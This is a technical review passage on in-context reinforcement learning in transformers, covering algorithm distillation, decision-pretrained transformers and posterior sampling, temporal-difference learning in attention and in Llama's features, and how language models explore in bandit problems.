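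P(aₜ | xₜ) = Σ_M P(M | xₜ) P(aₜ | xₜ, M)

where *x* is the context and *M* is the task. In words, it infers which task the source agent probably faces, then predicts what that agent would do in each possible task, weighted by how likely the task is. The same reasoning applies to anything else that affects the source agent's actions but doesn't appear in the context. The stage of training is one such thing. A source agent that learns by changing its weights doesn't record those weights in its history, and a context of a few episodes doesn't reveal how many came before.

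Suppose an excerpt is equally likely to come from a beginner, which succeeds in 10% of episodes and chooses 80% of its moves at random, or from a trained agent, which succeeds in 90% and chooses 5% at random. After two failed episodes, the probability that the agent is a beginner is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99, so the best prediction is that 79% of its next moves will be random. After two successes that share is 6%, and after one of each it is about 43%. The transformer samples its actions from these predictions, so in a new task its own failures would make it behave more randomly.

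In Dark Room, exploring after low returns is usually right, since an agent that has failed probably hasn't found the goal. But returns can also be low because even the best available option yields little reward. A transformer that has learned to associate low returns with early learning could then keep exploring after it has found that option. In an unusually generous environment, it could settle too soon on a mediocre option. In both cases, the general level of reward would change how much the transformer explores, regardless of what the rewards implied about particular options.

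The strength of this link should depend on the source algorithm. The version of UCB that Ma and colleagues imitated tries each arm once and then picks the one with the largest value of

average reward + 1 / √(number of pulls)

The full record contains everything this rule uses, so there is no hidden stage to infer. Adding the same amount to every reward would leave every choice unchanged, so a transformer that had copied the rule perfectly would not explore more just because all its rewards were low. One could test for this by raising or lowering all the rewards in a context by the same modest amount and checking whether exploration changes.

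Training histories can also be generated without a learning agent. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) replaced source agents with programs that were given the goal's location and added noise to their actions. In later work, Zisman and colleagues describe this noise as decaying on a schedule. The programs never react to rewards, yet transformers trained on these histories still learned to find new goals in Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door. The transformers must have learned to use rewards as clues, because the data contained no responses to rewards for them to imitate. Rewards in these histories are clues to both the goal's location and the amount of noise. This makes a link between low returns and random behaviour plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly any particular transformer relies on it.

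The idea that poor returns lead these transformers to explore therefore remains an inference. The LessWrong post contains a similar guess, that the transformer acts less competently the more its context resembles early training, but no test of it. A direct test would change the returns in the context and keep the actions the same. Laskin and colleagues supplied records of poor and good play, but this was not a direct test because the records differed in both returns and actions.

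Tarasov and colleagues manipulated a return, but it was a target rather than a reward the agent had received. They trained a version of algorithm distillation whose input at each step included the reward still to come in that episode, and at test time they set this number to the highest possible value. If high returns signal an agent that has settled on a strategy, this should suppress exploration and hurt performance in tasks that require search. Scores fell by only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of the four grid datasets, rose by 0.01 on the fourth, and didn't change in robot control. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that reduced exploration may explain the drops, but they didn't measure exploration, and most of the differences are within the variation between training runs.

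In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) did falsify rewards in the context, but they used transformers trained to predict the best action. They too measured performance rather than exploration.

The interrupted bandit offers another hint, since the interruption puts a long run of zero rewards into the context. The ordinary transformer with a long context could fit the whole record even with a 200-step interruption, but its regret still rose substantially once interruptions exceeded the 50 steps it had trained on. This would be expected if a run of zeros made it act as if it were early in learning. However, the longer records also put tokens at positions where the transformer had never had to make a prediction, which could cause the same failure. A marker in the input also distinguished the interruption's steps from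 real pulls, so the transformer could have learned to ignore those steps.

If the inference is right, changing the training goal should weaken the effect. The value-based transformers of Tarasov and colleagues are trained to predict reward and choose the action with the highest prediction, so their training doesn't push them to reproduce a beginner's random moves after a bad episode. Poor returns could still affect their choices by changing the rewards they predict.

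## Decision-pretrained transformers and posterior sampling

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate a reinforcement learner's actions, including the random ones it takes early in training. A decision-pretrained transformer instead learns to predict the best action in the current task, whatever the agent in its context did. In theory, this makes it a posterior sampler, which draws one guess about the environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that guess were true. Past rewards affect a posterior sampler only by changing its beliefs. In a game with fixed payoffs, it should therefore behave the same way whether its losses came in a streak or were scattered among its wins.

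### Training on the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method:

1. The experimenters draw a random task, such as a bandit with new payoffs or a room with a new hidden goal.
2. They collect a context of interactions in that task. The actions can come from random play, a learning algorithm or an expert.
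3. They pick a situation in the task, called the query, and label it with the optimal action.
4. They train the transformer to predict this label from the query and the context.

Training minimises

L(θ) = −E[ Σⱼ log P_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ) ]

where *s* is the query, *a\** is the optimal action, and Dⱼ is the first *j* interactions in the context. The sum trains the network to answer after any amount of experience. In a bandit there is only one situation, so the query is always the same.

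In a new task, the network can start with an empty context and sample actions from its predictions, or use a fixed record and take the action with the highest predicted probability of being best. Although the loss does not reward exploration, the network explores because, with little experience in the context, its predictions are spread across several actions that could still be best.

### Three wins and one loss

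Suppose two arms have independent chances of paying out, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Arm A has won three times and lost once, and nobody has tried arm B. By the formula from the six-round example, A's chance of paying out, *p*, averages (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. B's chance is higher than A's with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 1/3, so a posterior sampler picks B one third of the time. If A had instead won once and lost three times, its average would be 1/3, and a posterior sampler would pick B two thirds of the time.

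Training pushes the network towards these same numbers. Among all the training games that produce three wins and one loss on A, B is the best arm in a third. If the network gives B probability *q*, its average loss on those games is −(1/3) log q − (2/3) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/3. In general, the best possible prediction has the same form as in algorithm distillation, with the best action in place of the source agent's next one:

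P(a* = a | D) = Σ_M P(M | D) P(a is best in M)

Sampling from this distribution over tasks *M* gives the same result as drawing a task from current beliefs and taking its best action.

As in the rich-or-poor example, the order of outcomes doesn't matter, because three wins and one loss have likelihood p³(1 − p) wherever the loss falls. B's expected payoff is also 0.5 in both cases. The network picks B more often after losses on A because A looks worse, so a switch to B doesn't show that the losses changed its estimate of B.

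If payoffs in the training tasks are correlated across arms, the ideal network will also use results from one arm to judge another. But the training label is only the best action, so tracking how favourable a task is overall helps the network predict the label only when it affects which action is best, as it does when the agent can leave for a fixed payment.

### What the theory assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that a decision-pretrained transformer and a posterior sampler choose actions with the same probabilities if the network fits its training distribution exactly and the contexts satisfy a condition called compliance. Compliance means that the agent that produced a context chose its actions using only what it had observed. An expert that already knows the best arm violates compliance, because its choices reveal information that its observations don't contain. A network trained on such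 contexts can learn that an arm with many pulls is probably good, and this association could mislead it later, when the pulls in its context are its own. In one experiment, a network trained on contexts that favoured the best arm behaved more like a cautious method that avoids arms with few pulls.

In tasks with several steps, a posterior sampler keeps one guess about the task for a whole episode, whereas the basic network in effect draws a new guess at every step. The version in the proof therefore also takes the current episode's states and actions as input, which keeps later actions consistent with earlier ones. The experiments used the basic network.

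Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the assumption of a perfect fit with an error bound. They show that the network's total reward over T rounds differs from that of Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, by at most

c T² √R ( √(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε )

Here *n* is the number of training histories, N measures how many different behaviours the network could represent, and R is larger the more the training contexts differ from those Thompson sampling would produce. The term ε is the error of the best available network, *c* is a constant, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A transformer can also provably approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits with a number of layers that grows roughly as √T.

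More data tightens the bound, but it is loose at realistic sizes. With 500 rounds and 80,000 training games, T²/√n alone is about 880, while the total reward is at most 500 if each round's reward is at most 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained network is close to a posterior sampler.

### Results in bandits and mazes

The main bandit experiment used five arms with average payoffs between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Starting from an empty context, the network's regret over 500 pulls was about as low as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also worked at noise levels it hadn't trained on. Given fixed records of random play, it did as well as Thompson sampling and better than always choosing the arm with the highest average payoff in the records.

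Lee and colleagues used linear bandits to test whether the network could learn about one arm from another arm's rewards. In these games, each arm's average payoff is a weighted sum of features. The features stay the same across games and the weights change, so a reward from one arm is evidence about the others. The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The network had much less regret than that algorithm and nearly matched a method that was given the features in advance. It had learned this justified form of carry-over between arms from the training tasks alone.

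In a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, the network trained on 80 goals and was tested on 20 new ones. When its context contained random play with an average total reward of only 1.1, it earned an average return of 61.5. If the context included a visit to the goal, it went straight there. It also solved new rooms faster than algorithm distillation when both started with empty contexts, and learned more efficiently in a three-dimensional room where it had to use small images to find a box of the right colour. As with algorithm distillation, the bandit results are better evidence than the room results that the network can weigh many noisy rewards.

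The requirement for optimal labels can be relaxed. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on labels from agents that had learned each Dark Room task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and it did about as well as the network trained on optimal labels.

### Testing for posterior sampling

Different rules can earn similar rewards, so a network that matches Thompson sampling's regret isn't necessarily a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues tested the action probabilities directly. They defined a posterior sampler broadly, allowing any starting beliefs and any fixed rule for turning a guess about the environment into an action, so a network can't fail simply because it started with the wrong beliefs.

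One condition Chen and colleagues tested is sufficient-statistic invariance. In ordinary bandits with fixed payoffs, a posterior sampler needs only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm, so two contexts with the same totals should give the same action probabilities. They altered contexts in two ways that preserve these totals. Sorting rearranged the action–reward pairs from lowest reward to highest. Replacement changed each arm's rewards to that arm's average plus random noise that summed to zero.

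The other condition, the martingale property, requires that a learner's beliefs not drift in a predictable direction when it simulates future results from its own predictions. In the worked example, the player expects another pull of A to win with probability 2/3. A win would lower the probability of choosing B to 2/7, and a loss would raise it to 3/7. The average is (2/3)(2/7) + (1/3)(3/7) = 1/3, which is the current probability of choosing B. If a loss raised B's probability to 1/2 instead, the average would be 0.36, so a learner that overreacts to losses can fail this test.

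The original network predicts only actions and can't simulate future rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants, DPT′ and GDPT, that also predict rewards. They tested small four-layer networks on five-armed bandits with continuous (Gaussian) or win-or-lose (Bernoulli) rewards, and on ten-armed linear bandits. Each invariance test used 5,000 new games, with contexts of up to 500 rounds. Each martingale test used 5,000 simulated continuations of a single starting context.

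| Network | What it learns to predict | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best action | Failed all | Not possible |
| DPT′ | Best action and its reward | Failed all | Failed all |
| GDPT | Next action and reward in Thompson sampling's records | Failed all | Failed 78 of 80 |

In Gaussian bandits, GDPT failed both kinds of test, but its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. A model can therefore perform near-optimally while making updates that no posterior sampler would make.

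Chen and colleagues report p-values rather than effect sizes, and with 5,000 games even a small shift can give a tiny p-value. The p-values imply that the original network's average shift ranged from about 0.08 to more than 0.5 times the shift's standard deviation across games, measured along the combination of arms where it is clearest. The shifts are systematic, but the p-values don't show how many percentage points the network's choices moved.

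The martingale failures of DPT′ are weak evidence against exact posterior sampling, because even a perfect DPT′ should fail. Its reward labels always come from the best arm, so after three wins and one loss on A, an ideal DPT′ would give an imagined pull of B a 0.79 chance of winning, although B's expected payoff is only 0.5. Across imagined pulls of both arms, the probability of choosing B would drift from 0.333 to about 0.365 in a single round. GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it learns to predict ordinary rewards as they occur. Its failures are better evidence, though they concern only a few starting contexts.

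### Whether recent losses count for more

Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the original network and DPT′ so that the order of the context could not affect them. Sorting then made no difference, but replacing the rewards still changed the action probabilities. They conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main reason for the violations. But the replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 in the training games. A true posterior sampler for these games would ignore the difference, but a trained network may have handled unfamiliar contexts badly, so this failure may be weak evidence about ordinary play.

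The sorting results don't show whether the networks give recent losses more weight than old ones. Sorting puts low rewards early and high rewards late, so a network that overweighted recent results should favour whichever arms had the late high rewards. Chen and colleagues don't report whether this happened, and their test could not have detected it in the Gaussian and Bernoulli games. The test averages the change in probability for each numbered arm over thousands of random games. Every arm is equally likely to have the late high rewards, so if a network treated all arms alike, the changes for each arm would average to zero, however strongly the network favoured recent rewards. The failures in these games must therefore come from shifts that favour particular arm numbers, which violate invariance but aren't responses to streaks. This objection doesn't apply to linear bandits, where the arms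 aren't interchangeable, but Chen and colleagues don't report the direction of the shifts there either.

One way to test whether a learner gives more weight to earlier or later outcomes would be to move a single loss within an arm's record and track how often the learner picks that arm. A posterior sampler picks untried arm B one third of the time whether A's record is loss, win, win, win or win, win, win, loss. A learner that updates its beliefs in the same way but gives each outcome only 80% of the weight of the one after it would pick B about 31% of the time after the first record and 40% after the second. Weighting recent results more heavily would make sense if payoffs drifted over time, since those results would then be better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained their networks only on games with fixed payoffs, where a loss is equally good evidence whenever it occurs.

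The size of any order effect probably depends on the architecture. Lee and colleagues left out the vectors that mark each token's position because they reasoned that order rarely matters in these contexts. Chen and colleagues included them in their main networks, which made it easier for order to have an effect. Order can still affect the output without these vectors, because each position can attend only to the tokens before it.

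### Scaling to many domains

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up to 928 million parameters in *Vintix II*. They trained the network on 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and building management, and held back 46 tasks for testing. Many of these tasks need continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, and several different actions may be reasonable. The network therefore starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form an action, so different starting numbers can lead to different actions.

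Polubarov and colleagues removed the position vectors and shuffled the context during training. Its order therefore carried no information, so the network had little opportunity to learn to respond to streaks.

With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, the network reached 102% of the expert's score on new driving tasks, on a scale where random play scores zero, and between 78% and 100% in three other domains. Starting from an empty context, it did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but worse in the other two, which both involve robot manipulation. Its largest gain over a predecessor trained by algorithm distillation was 63%, in one of the two manipulation domains. But the newer network also had about three times as much training data, so the change of method may not explain the whole gain.

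Polubarov and colleagues found that the network's actions became less varied as they increased the demonstrations in its context from none to 500 steps. They describe this as consistent with posterior sampling, but any learner that becomes more confident or copies the expert would show the same pattern. The training contexts came from experts with random noise added to their actions. These experts had already learned their tasks, so the contexts don't satisfy the compliance condition in the original proof. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's ability to explore in new tasks is still limited.

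### Writing the beliefs down

Instead of hoping that a network learns to update beliefs correctly, Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, do part of the calculation with an explicit formula. Their system, SPICE, attaches several separate value predictors to a transformer. The average of their predictions is the starting estimate μ for each action, and their disagreement shows how uncertain it is. In a bandit, the estimate after *n* pulls with average reward r̄ is

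m = (Kμ + n r̄) / (K + n)

where K is the number of imaginary pulls that the starting estimate is worth. The player in the six-round example used the same formula, with K = 2 and μ = 0.5. SPICE then picks the action with the highest value of

m + β σ / √(K + n)

where σ is the assumed noise in the rewards and β controls how much it explores. This is a form of UCB rather than posterior sampling. Berkes and colleagues prove that regret in bandits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that a bad starting estimate adds only a fixed cost.

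They also trained a decision-pretrained transformer on bandit contexts whose "best action" labels were random arms. Its final regret was about a hundred times that of SPICE, which performed almost as well as ordinary UCB. In Dark Room, with the last random move as the label, the decision-pretrained transformer earned almost no reward, while SPICE learned quickly. These experiments show that the original method depends on informative labels. They provide little evidence of how well it updates when the labels are good, because using the rewards could not help it predict random labels.

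The formula uses only each arm's count and average reward, so in that step the order of rewards can't matter and a reward from A can't change the estimate for B. Treating the arms separately is correct when they are independent but a mistake in the rich-or-poor environment described earlier. SPICE's starting estimates could still carry information between arms and introduce order effects, because the value predictors use a representation that the transformer builds from the query and the context.

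Other contexts leave out the overall level of reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces rewards with comparisons that show only which of two actions or two whole attempts was better. A network trained on these contexts with optimal-action labels still adapted well to new tasks. If the comparisons depend only on differences in reward, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the context unchanged, so the network can learn which actions are better but not whether rewards are generally high or low.

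## What trained networks store about past rewards

A network that receives actual rewards as input could learn how favourable the environment is overall, but training encourages this only if it improves performance on the training tasks. In a bandit problem with independent arms, the network needs only the wins and losses on each arm.

### Wins and losses on each arm

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks keep this kind of summary. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps, for which they could calculate how a Bayes-optimal agent would behave. Such an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that earn the most expected reward over the whole game, including whatever it gains from exploring. The trained networks behaved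 almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal workings, using a test from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if a fixed translation turns every internal state of B into a state of A that gives the same output, and the states still correspond after each new input. They gave the trained network and the ideal agent identical histories, fitted a translator between their states, and measured the errors.

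Translating the network's state into the ideal agent's state worked well, so the network had kept the information an ideal agent needs. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the network had also kept information it didn't need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put an ideal predictor of coin flips in the same state, but may put the network in two different states. The network can therefore store the order of outcomes even when order has almost no effect on its behaviour in the training tasks. This extra information could affect its behaviour more in an unfamiliar task.

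In the bandit tasks, a translator could recover the counts well even from the states of untrained networks, because a large random recurrent network gives nearly every history its own state. The close match in the trained networks' outputs is better evidence that training taught them to use the counts.

The same problem affects any search for a favourability estimate. If a network stores one win in two pulls on the left arm and three in four on the right, an experimenter can work out that it won four of its six pulls. Decoding the average reward from a network's state therefore doesn't show that the network calculates or uses it.

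A Bayes-optimal agent also has no general tendency to become cautious after losses. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral towards risk and ambiguity, because they consider only expected return and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. Producing agents that were sensitive to risk or ambiguity required changing the training procedure.

### Temporal-difference learning

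In a maze, a good move may not pay off until several steps later, so counting the rewards that immediately follow each move isn't enough. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of each state, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted. After a step from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, it calculates

δ = r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

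v(s) ← v(s) + α δ

Here δ is the prediction error, γ is the discount, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose an agent walks from a hall to a staircase and gets no reward. It currently values the hall at 0.20 and the staircase at 0.60, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.34, so the hall's value rises to 0.37. It rises without any reward because the hall leads somewhere better than the agent expected. A bandit has no next state to value, so δ is the same prediction error as in the six-round example.

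In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) showed how attention can perform temporal difference (TD) updates. They used linear attention, a simplified form that doesn't convert the products of queries and keys into proportions. Each token contains one step's state, next state and reward. With suitable weights, each layer performs one TD update using every step in the context, so a 15-layer network makes 15 updates in a single forward pass. The entry that initially holds a step's reward holds that step's prediction error in later layers. To update the value of a queried state, each layer adds up these errors, giving more weight to steps that began in similar states.

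Ordinary transformers use the standard form described earlier, called softmax attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, constructed weights for this case. Each layer then calculates

v(s) ← v(s) + α Σₖ Kₛₖ δₖ

where *k* runs over the steps in the context and Kₛₖ is the proportion of attention that state *s* gives to step *k*. The proportions add up to 1 and are never exactly zero, so an outcome in one place has some effect on the value of every other place.

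Suppose the context also includes a step in a cellar with a prediction error of −1. If 96% of the attention from the hall goes to its own step and 4% to the cellar's, the hall's value rises to 0.34 instead of 0.37. With an 80% to 20% split, it rises only to 0.24. This carry-over comes from imprecise attention rather than from any inference that the hall and cellar share a cause. If attention were spread evenly over all the steps, every state's value would move by the average prediction error, and one bad outcome would lower them all equally.

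Xie and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values if each state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to its own steps, which is 95% when γ = 0.9. The context must also be long and include every state. The guarantee is weak for shallow networks because, with γ = 0.9, it ensures only that each layer removes a fixed share of the remaining error, and that share is less than 5%. After 15 layers, the bound still allows more than 46% of the initial error to remain, plus an error that depends on context length.

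These constructions estimate how good a fixed policy is. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of linear attention can also run two methods that improve the policy. SARSA learns the value of each action in each state, and its prediction error uses the value of the action the agent actually took next. Actor-critic learning uses the same prediction errors to update both a value estimate (the critic) and a separate policy (the actor).

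In this set-up, the transformer outputs updated parameters rather than an action. An ordinary program uses the parameters to choose the next 20 moves, then feeds those moves, their rewards and the parameters back into the transformer. Older rewards are retained only through their effect on the parameters. The transformer is therefore an update rule inside a larger agent, unlike a network that reads a growing history and chooses its own actions.

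Two later papers describe further methods. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) uses a softmax layer to favour the most valuable next action and a linear layer to apply a version of Q-learning, which can learn about a better policy than the one that collected the data. *PolicyAttention* (2026) builds a policy-improvement method from standard softmax attention.

### What training finds

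A proof that some set of weights performs TD learning doesn't show that training will find those weights. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a three-layer linear transformer, whose layers shared the same weights, on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states. Training adjusted the weights only to make the network's value estimates more accurate, and didn't require it to do TD learning internally. Across 30 runs, the average learned weights closely matched those in the proof.

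TD learning emerged only when the training tasks varied enough. It did not emerge when Wang and colleagues kept either the movement probabilities or the description of the states fixed across tasks. Their theory shows that once a one-layer network's weights are in a certain family, which includes weights that perform TD learning, average training updates keep them there. It doesn't show that training gets them there.

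Xie and colleagues found similar weights in small softmax networks, though they had fixed some weights so that the layers couldn't overwrite the states or rewards. Attention first became concentrated on each state's own steps, and the weights that calculate prediction errors began to form only after that. They proved that the constructed weights minimise a training loss when the context and then the number of layers become very large. That loss is zero wherever the average training update is zero, so other solutions can minimise it too.

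Liang and Lai prove convergence, but only for linear attention that starts close to the right weights and is trained to copy SARSA or actor-critic updates. In their experiments, training from small random weights on 5,000 tasks reproduced the constructed weights almost perfectly, and the network nearly matched its teacher on 100 new tasks. This is good evidence that a network can learn the method, but weaker evidence that it would discover the method without a teacher. A version with single-head softmax attention fell short of the teacher.

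A network with a different training goal can learn something quite different. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained three-layer decision-pretrained transformers to find a hidden reward in 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes. In the grids, the network often went straight to the reward when it appeared only once in the context. They then tried to predict each state's value from the network's activations. In the branching mazes, this worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent across the maze. It worked well in the grids, but the activations matched straight-line distance to the reward better than they matched the true value of each state.

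The grid network seemed to work out its own position and the reward's, then move towards the reward. In the branching mazes, the network seemed to mark tokens on the path from the entrance to the reward. If the current state was on that path, the network read the correct turn from the marked tokens. Otherwise, it usually headed back towards the entrance. Blocking its attention to tokens between its current position and the reward did not stop it from choosing correctly, which is further evidence that it does not plan step by step when it chooses.

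These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the networks had different tasks. Fang and Rajan's network had to predict the best action, and in a maze with one reward, the reward's location is enough to do that. The networks of Wang and colleagues had to predict amounts of reward. What a network stores about past rewards therefore depends heavily on what it is trained to predict.

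### Prediction errors in Llama

A general language model learns mainly by predicting text, so it is less obvious why it would calculate values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of TD learning in Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the first seven episodes of each run. It did much better than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model described the larger model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards.

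Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a long vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, one feature correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of the fitted Q-learning model. Its activity also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the links between states partway through a run.

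Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with prediction errors did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. In another experiment, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted better when the context contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Removing four features that tracked prediction errors made its predictions much worse.

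This is fairly strong evidence that Llama uses something related to prediction errors, but it doesn't establish that the model runs a TD algorithm. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and Demircan and colleagues chose this feature because it had the highest correlation they found. The control feature may also have been rarely active, in which case removing it would change little. When they set the main feature to −10, later layers represented values and prediction errors less clearly, but these features are never negative in normal operation, so the change may have disrupted the model more generally. A more specific test would raise the feature after an ordinary outcome and check whether Llama then chose the same option more often.

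The feature may not be specific to reward either. In a third task, Llama read a sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network of linked points, with no rewards. Some of its features still tracked TD errors in predictions about which points would come up later. Removing the feature that best matched these errors cut Llama's accuracy at predicting the next name from 24.3% to 18.9%. TD-like signals in a language model could therefore be part of a general method for predicting sequences.

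A later analysis in *Reward Is Enough* examined attention in Qwen3-32B while the model revised creative writing. Each earlier attempt in its context had a score of 1 or 10. Many attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer, attended more to high-scoring attempts, and others attended more to low-scoring ones. This doesn't show that the scores caused the difference. The attempts may also have differed in quality, and if high scores were more common late in the context, a head that favours recent text would show the same pattern.

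### When favourability is worth learning

Training should produce a favourability estimate when reward levels vary between tasks, the options in a task share that level, and knowing it changes the best action. The rich-or-poor example met all three conditions. The reward level can matter even when the agent has no outside option, because it affects whether an untried arm is worth exploring.

Suppose each arm's average payoff has two parts, a level shared by the whole machine and a part of its own. The shared level varies across games with variance τ², and the arms' own parts vary with variance σ². If both follow normal distributions and an agent has learned the payoffs of *k* arms accurately, its best estimate for an untried arm is

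m + [kτ² / (kτ² + σ²)] (x̄ − m)

where *m* is the average payoff across all games and x̄ is the average of the *k* payoffs it has learned. Let *m* be 0.5, and suppose the agent knows that one arm pays 0.2 and another pays 0.4. If the level never varies, an untried third arm is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If the two variances are equal, the third arm is worth only 0.37, and with one round left the agent should stay with the arm that pays 0.4.

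The average in this formula counts each arm once, however often the agent has pulled it. If the agent has pulled the better arm 90 times and the worse one 10 times, its average reward per pull is 0.38, while the average across arms is 0.30. If the formula used 0.38, the agent would value the untried arm at 0.42 and wrongly switch to it. A running average of recent rewards is a poor substitute for favourability because it also reflects how well the agent has been choosing.

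Tracking the overall level of reward can also help a network when rewards change during a task. Suppose an agent stopped choosing arm B when B's average reward was 0.4, and arm A's average has since fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. If the arms rise and fall together, B's average has probably fallen too, and a network trained on such tasks should learn to treat recent losses on one arm as evidence about the others. But if the arms change independently, A's fall is not evidence about B, and treating it as such would make the network too slow to return to B, which may now be the better choice.

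Demircan and colleagues found a feature that responded to changes in reward. However, a prediction error, like mood in Eldar and Niv's model, tracks these changes rather than the overall level of reward.

Wang and colleagues constructed a transformer that keeps a running average of reward. It uses average-reward TD learning, which subtracts this average from each new reward before calculating the prediction error. Two attention heads and some spare space in each token are enough to implement this. They left open whether training would produce these weights.

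A network that worked this way could undervalue options it encountered during a good run, which is the opposite of the bias in people with unstable moods in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A reward of 0.5 counts as −0.3 when the running average is 0.8 and as +0.3 when it is 0.2, so two options that give the same reward could end up with different values.

Mikulik and colleagues, Fang and Rajan, and Demircan and colleagues all looked for other quantities, so their results don't settle whether trained agents keep a separate favourability estimate. One test would be to train two identical networks, one on games with independent arms and one on games with a shared level, and then give both the same record of losses on one arm. Only the second should lower its estimate of an arm it has never tried. If an activation direction in that network tracked the shared level, steering along it should change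 how the network treats untried arms but barely affect its estimates of well-tested ones.

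## Language models on bandit problems

A language model may track prediction errors, as Llama seems to, and still choose badly. Bandit experiments measure its choices. The experimenter describes the arms in words, lists the model's past choices and rewards, and asks for the next choice. In 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 this way on two-armed bandits, and it did slightly worse than a greedy player, which always picks the arm with the best average reward so far. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) that those games were too short to tell a greedy player from a good one.

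### Exploring too little or too evenly

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran longer games and varied the prompts. In their main bandit, one of five arms paid 1 with probability 0.6 and the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. An easier version had four arms, with probabilities of 0.75 for the best and 0.25 for the rest. Most games lasted 100 rounds. The players were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each prompt combined five choices:

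- The arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration against taking the best-looking arm.
- The history was a raw list of rounds or a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first.

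These choices give 32 prompt designs. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so it played only ten representative set-ups on the main bandit, with ten games each. It was still clearly the best of the three models and the only one to explore adequately, but in just one set-up. That set-up used buttons, the hint, the summary and written reasoning, with a reminder to reason and no randomness in the output.

The other set-ups failed in one of two ways. In most of them, GPT-4 often abandoned the best arm early and never chose it again. In others, it kept choosing all the arms almost equally often, regardless of their rewards. The table shows both failures in 100-round games. Evenness is the share of rounds spent on the least-chosen arm, scaled so that 1 means all arms were chosen equally often.

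| Player | Games with no pull of the best arm in the second half | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy player | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering in probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 |

A model that has abandoned the best arm can't recover by playing longer, because it gets no new evidence about that arm. In a 500-round version with the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in more than 60% of 20 games. Choosing all arms equally often avoids this problem but wastes most of the rounds on worse arms.

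The evidence that the summary was essential is weaker than the headline result suggests. Krishnamurthy and colleagues replayed the successful prompt in 40 games of 200 rounds, with and without the summary. GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in 3% of games with the summary and 12% without it, or about one game versus five, but the median reward was higher without it. The researchers relied on abandonment because rewards are very noisy in short games, and because abandoning the best arm loses more reward the longer a game lasts. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the one success depend on a forecast of how longer games would go.

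Most GPT-4 set-ups did well on the easier bandit, where greedy play usually works. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) similarly reports that a suitably prompted GPT-4 was competitive with standard algorithms once the best arm's advantage reached 0.4, but that models without explicit instructions to explore often committed early to a poor arm.

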